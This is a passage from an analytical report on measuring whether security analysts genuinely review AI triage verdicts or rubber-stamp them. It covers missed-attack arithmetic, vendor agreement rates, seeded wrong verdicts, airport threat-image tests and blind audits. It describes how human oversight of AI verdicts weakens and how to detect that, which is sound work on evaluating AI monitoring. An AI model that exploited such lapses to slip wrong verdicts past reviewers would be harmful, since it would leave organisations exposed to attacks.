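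Suppose analysts have adapted to a q of 0.5% and accept 99% of wrong verdicts, as the ideal analyst in the second row would. If attackers then find a weakness that raises q to 5%, 1,000 benign verdicts will include 50 attacks, and the analysts will let 49 or 50 of them through. Analysts who still accepted 46% of wrong verdicts would let through 23. Analysts who save effort by relying on last month's error rate can therefore miss many more attacks before anyone knows that the rate has changed.

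### Attacks that get past both

The most important measure for the organization is how many attacks get past both the AI and the analyst. These attacks make up q × a of all benign verdicts, which at the trial's rates is 5% × 0.46, or 2.3%. If a better model reduces q to 0.5%, the share cannot exceed 0.5%, even if analysts accept every verdict unread. If they continue to accept 46% of the wrong verdicts, the share falls to 0.23%.

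| Model and analysts | Attacks that pass, per 1,000 benign verdicts |
|---|---|
| q of 5%, analysts accept 46% of wrong verdicts | 23 |
| q of 3%, analysts accept everything | 30 |
| q of 0.5%, analysts accept everything | 5 |
| q of 0.5%, analysts accept 46% of wrong verdicts | 2.3 |

These calculations again use the trial's group averages and compare the same alerts before and after a model upgrade. Approval can become almost worthless even as the organization becomes safer, because the upgraded model avoids the mistakes that analysts used to catch.

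The second row shows that a modest improvement in the model can let more attacks through. At the trial's rates, analysts catch 54% of the wrong benign verdicts. If analysts stop checking altogether, a new model must therefore eliminate more than 54% of those verdicts to reduce the number of attacks that get through, and the model in the second row eliminates only 40%. A team that expects checking to lapse after an upgrade needs to know what share of wrong benign verdicts its analysts were catching before.

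The comparison counts all attacks equally, regardless of the harm they do. If the better model catches hundreds of crude phishing emails that the weaker model marked benign but still misses a carefully targeted email, total harm may fall much less than the number of missed attacks. Processing more alerts can also offset the gain. A team that uses the better model to process ten times as many alerts, and accepts every benign verdict, could let 50 attacks through instead of 23, although some of those 50 would be in alerts that nobody used to open.

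## How to tell review from rubber-stamping

A team has to compare how often its analysts approve wrong verdicts with how often they approve right ones to find out whether they are reviewing or rubber-stamping. Few teams appear to have done this. Rheault (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of using AI responsibly in such work. Rheault found only one directly relevant test, in which ten experts judged deceptive threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones. Their approval did not depend on whether a report was authentic, which is the pattern of rubber-stamping even if they read each report in full.

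### Agreement rates

If 0.5% of verdicts are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with the AI 99.5% of the time and a rubber-stamper agrees 100% of the time. A few needless rejections can hide that difference of half a percentage point. An analyst who catches all five mistakes in 1,000 verdicts but also rejects 20 correct ones agrees 97.5% of the time.

Stellar Cyber, which sells AI triage, announced in 2026 that its AI and the analysts in its customer trials "almost always agree." A news summary, ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, puts the agreement rate at 99.7%, based on customers' end-of-trial reports. The table gives four situations that would each produce this rate if analysts rejected no correct verdicts.

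| AI verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts that analysts accept | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | None | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 99.7% |
| 3% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 97% | 99.7% |

The cases where analysts disagreed with the AI would be more useful than the 99.7% agreement rate. ThreatCluster reports 8,047 closures, or 64% of the AI's decisions, which implies about 12,600 decisions. The trials covered 138,475 alerts, so each decision may have covered several. If the agreement rate refers to these decisions, analysts disagreed with the AI about 38 times. Someone could reinvestigate those cases to see who was right, but this would not reveal how many wrong verdicts the analysts had approved.

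What counts as agreement also matters. Stellar Cyber describes closing false positives "before a human ever opens them." An analyst agrees with such a closure only by not objecting to it, and Stellar Cyber does not say in the announcement whether it counted these closures as agreement.

An agreement rate is better evidence of the AI's accuracy when analysts ignore the AI. Elastic measures how often the AI's verdict matches the reason the analyst gives for closing the case. It reports that this rate rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the AI more background, including the outcomes of past cases. When the rate was around 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries, so they were judging more or less independently. After the change, they began double-checking the summary and closing the case right away.

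The extra background probably improved the AI, but some of the 32-point rise could come from analysts adopting its verdicts. Elastic has since made adopting them easier with a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case.

CrowdStrike (2025) likewise cites more than 98% agreement with its own experts as proof of accuracy, and the product's data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, defines accuracy as agreement with those experts. A test on alerts with established answers is more informative because it measures the share of verdicts that are wrong. In CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a newer system classified 82.6% of such alerts correctly overall. At the confidence setting intended for automatic closing, 2% of its benign verdicts were wrong.

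### Decision times, opened evidence and overrides

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and for complex cases that take no longer to review than simpler ones. Both are reasonable warning signs, but they can have innocent explanations. Analysts get faster with practice, and a better summary leaves them less to read. If ten copies of an alert arrive together, a careful analyst may spend 15 minutes on one and a few seconds on each of the others.

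Decision time is most useful for showing that an analyst skipped a check. If a log search takes at least 30 seconds, an analyst who approves a verdict after five seconds has not run one for that ticket. Elastic instructs its AI to write the top line of the summary for "an analyst who has 5 seconds", so its designers expected some very fast approvals. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the analyst checked the verdict, because they may have left the ticket open while doing something else.

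Software can also record whether analysts open the evidence behind a verdict. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a list of findings that an analyst can expand one by one. A manager could compare how many findings the same analyst opens on routine alerts and on alerts about an administrator's account, where the stakes are higher. If the analyst doesn't check more on the administrator alerts, Mitchell and colleagues would treat that as a sign that review has lapsed. But an analyst who opens few findings may already know the answer, or the summary may contain everything needed.

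An analyst may open evidence without taking it in, as the space-capsule experiments showed. Analysts who know that managers count their clicks can also open logs without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. They also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

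Overrides are more informative if the team counts them separately for benign and malicious verdicts. An overall override rate of 5% could come entirely from analysts rejecting false alarms among the malicious verdicts. This was nearly the case in the university field study, where analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts.

An analyst who never overrides a benign verdict may not have seen a wrong one. If 0.5% of benign verdicts are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes in 200 verdicts and a 5% chance in 600. If only 0.05% are wrong, the chance of finding none in 600 rises to 74%. A manager therefore needs an independent estimate of the AI's error rate to judge whether a long run without overrides is suspicious.

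The queue's rules also affect how many overrides a team records. Stellar Cyber advises analysts to prioritize alerts that its AI calls true positives or inconclusive. A team that follows this advice will record fewer overrides of false-positive verdicts because its analysts look at fewer of those verdicts.

A falling override rate is similarly hard to interpret, since the AI may be improving or the analysts may be deferring to it more. Recording the reason for each override helps a little, because a later reader can check whether it was correct. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organizations to log each override and the reasons for it. Stellar Cyber's software logs every override but makes the reason optional.

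### Seeded wrong verdicts

A team can measure wrong acceptance directly by placing verdicts it knows are wrong in the queue. The randomized phishing trial did this. The ICO suggests a workplace version it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors "canaries" and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgment.

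To make a seeded benign verdict, a team could run a harmless imitation of an attack on its own network, so that the alert and the surrounding logs are real. It would then replace the AI's verdict with "benign" and attach a plausible explanation. Before the team uses the seed, someone who has not seen the answer should confirm that the available logs contain evidence against the verdict that an analyst could find. Otherwise, even a careful analyst might accept the verdict.

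The team also needs the acceptance rate for correct verdicts, because an analyst who rejects everything would catch every seed and be useless.

The number of seeds a team needs depends on how precise the estimate must be. For an acceptance rate p and a margin of error d, the usual formula at 95% confidence is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d². The acceptance rate for wrong benign verdicts in the phishing trial was 0.46. With that rate and a margin of error of 0.10, n is 95.4, so the team needs 96 seeds.

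| Seeded wrong verdicts | Margin of error around 46% |
|---|---|
| 12 | 28 points |
| 24 | 20 points |
| 96 | 10 points |
| 382 | 5 points |

These figures apply to a team's average in one direction, so measuring the acceptance of wrong malicious verdicts takes about 96 more trials. The formula also assumes each seed is a separate trial. Showing the same four seeds to 24 analysts gives 96 answers, but one unusually deceptive seed could distort a quarter of them.

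A team that reviews 1,000 benign verdicts a day could collect 96 answers in about ten days by adding ten seeded wrong verdicts a day. If 0.5% of its ordinary verdicts are wrong, the seeds would roughly triple the share of wrong verdicts in the queue. Since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, the analysts might perform better during the test than before or after it.

Seeding has other risks. Analysts may learn to recognize seeds from details such as old dates or a test account's name, and then score well without checking real alerts any better. Analysts who resent the tests, or can't tell planted mistakes from the AI's own, may lose trust and start rejecting correct verdicts. Telling them in advance that seeds exist makes the test less deceptive but may make them more alert.

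A seed, meaning a wrong verdict planted as a test, can also set off a real response. If an analyst approves a wrong malicious verdict, the software may isolate a healthy machine. If an analyst correctly rejects a benign verdict on an imitation attack, senior staff may spend hours responding to it. The software therefore has to intercept the analyst's decision and reveal the seed immediately. For the same reason, a team should never plant a benign verdict on a live attack.

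The team must also keep seeds out of the AI's records. Elastic's AI reads the closure reasons from the past 30 days of cases and is instructed to treat the analyst's choice as the truth. If an analyst accepted a seeded benign verdict and the ticket stayed in those records, the AI would learn that an imitation attack was harmless.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have run tests of this kind for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing scanners that randomly showed baggage screeners fictional guns and other threats and recorded their responses, a technique called threat image projection. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes over 20 years of support for the program.

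The scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the scanner added it. If so, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added image. This immediate feedback prevents unwanted responses to test images, such as evacuating the checkpoint.

The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests the researchers used.

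Screeners who caught more projected threats also tended to catch more real ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in projection score went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a 90% score on projections does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats. If planted errors in a SOC are also easier to catch than real mistakes, the measured rate of wrong acceptances will be too low.

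Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projections. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. In a SOC, an imitation attack surrounded by genuine logs would probably be more convincing than an old alert pasted into today's queue.

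The average projection score at Buser's airport also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A SOC that reuses its seeds would face the same uncertainty.

Buser and colleagues' results also suggest that ranking individual analysts would take many more seeds than estimating a team's average. When scores were below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners had high scores and were hard to tell apart.

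With enough projections, an airport can see when performance declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, describes a study in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload and fell faster as the shift went on. A SOC could look for the same pattern in its seed results, but it would need far more than 96 seeds to compare one hour with another.

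Airport screening is only a partial precedent, because the screeners in these studies looked for threats without an AI telling them a bag was safe. The results support planting known errors to measure vigilance, but they do not predict how often an analyst will accept a wrong verdict.

### Blind re-examination of closed alerts

To measure how analysts handle the AI's own mistakes, rather than ones planted as a test, a team can give a random sample of past alerts to another analyst. That analyst investigates them without seeing the AI's verdict or the earlier decision.

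Measuring how often analysts accept naturally occurring errors takes far more work. If 0.5% of benign verdicts are wrong, the team must recheck about 19,200 to find 96 errors, enough to estimate an acceptance rate near 46% to within ten percentage points. At 30 minutes each, Google's figure for a typical manual analysis, this would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of one analyst's time. If 2% are wrong, as in CrowdStrike's test, the team would still need to recheck about 4,800 verdicts.

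The sample has to include both the verdicts analysts approved and those they overrode. A sample of approved closures alone would reveal some wrong acceptances, but not what share of the AI's mistakes analysts approved.

Smaller audits can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If an auditor rechecks 600 randomly chosen closures and finds no mistakes, the upper limit is about 0.5% at 95% confidence, because a sample that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%. A SOC that closes 1,000 alerts a day could therefore pass the audit while wrongly closing five a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require rechecking about 3,000 closures and finding no mistakes.

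Some security companies already check samples of their finished work. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe the practice at Expel, which treats each day's roughly 500 alerts, 30 investigations and two or three incidents as separate batches. Expel borrows its sampling rules from manufacturing, where an inspector examines part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it. The current international standard for these rules is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

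Batch inspection is good at finding common faults, such as missing notes, but it usually misses rare ones. Suppose a team rechecks 20 of 500 closed alerts each day, and 0.5% of the closures are wrong. Each day's sample has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong closure, and the team would need 30 days to reach 600 rechecks.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they had the error rates of the phishing trial's Control group, they would miss about 17% of wrong closures, and 600 clean rechecks would leave a ceiling of 0.6% instead of 0.5%. They would also raise about 210 false alarms in 600 rechecks, which someone would have to investigate before the team could call the audit clean. The trial gives no reason to treat one person's second opinion as the truth, though auditors reading logs without a time incentive might do better.

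### Reading one SOC's figures

Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 analysts approve every benign verdict before an alert closes. Their team collects these results over three months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Benign verdicts reviewed | 60,000 |
| Approved | 59,850 (99.75%) |
| Overridden | 150, of which 45 proved to be attack alerts |
| Average decision time | 20 seconds |
| Approvals in which the analyst opened a log | 15% |
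| Seeded wrong benign verdicts accepted | 60 of 96 |
| Approved closures rechecked blind | 600, with no mistakes found |

The approval rate is weak evidence of the AI's accuracy. Analysts decided quickly and opened few logs, which shows that they relied on the summary for most approvals. They may have been right to do so if most alerts were routine.

Analysts accepted 62.5% of the seeded wrong verdicts, which puts the acceptance rate for wrong verdicts between about 53% and 72%. They accepted nearly all of the ordinary benign verdicts, so their decisions clearly depended on something in the evidence, and the team as a whole was not rubber-stamping. But they still accepted most of the wrong verdicts, so the manager should not describe the approval step as a reliable check.

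The average probably hides differences between analysts. Each of the 12 analysts saw eight seeds, and three accepted all eight. If all 12 had the same acceptance rate, three or more would accept every seed in only about one in 400 such tests. But an analyst who accepts 80% of wrong verdicts would still accept eight in a row about one time in six. The manager has good reason to give those three analysts more seeds, but not enough evidence to accuse any of them of approving everything unread.

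The team can also roughly estimate how many attacks it missed. If analysts caught 37.5% of the AI's real mistakes, as they did with the seeded ones, then the 45 they caught came from a total of 120, and they wrongly accepted the other 75. Uncertainty in the seed results alone puts the number of wrong acceptances anywhere from about 50 to 117. It could be higher if real mistakes are harder to spot than seeded ones.

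The clean audit is consistent with this estimate. If 75 of the 59,850 closures were wrong, a random sample of 600 would include none of them nearly half the time. Based on the audit alone, there could be as many as 300 wrong closures. The audit does help rule out a much higher error rate, such as 1%, but the team would need to recheck about 2,400 closures to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the estimated 75.

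The 45 confirmed attack alerts support a firmer conclusion, because they do not depend on the seeds or the audit. Auto-closing would have closed all 45 before an analyst saw them. Analysts spent about 333 hours making decisions to catch them, or 7.4 hours per confirmed attack alert. The team would have to trace each attack to learn whether another alert would have exposed it anyway.
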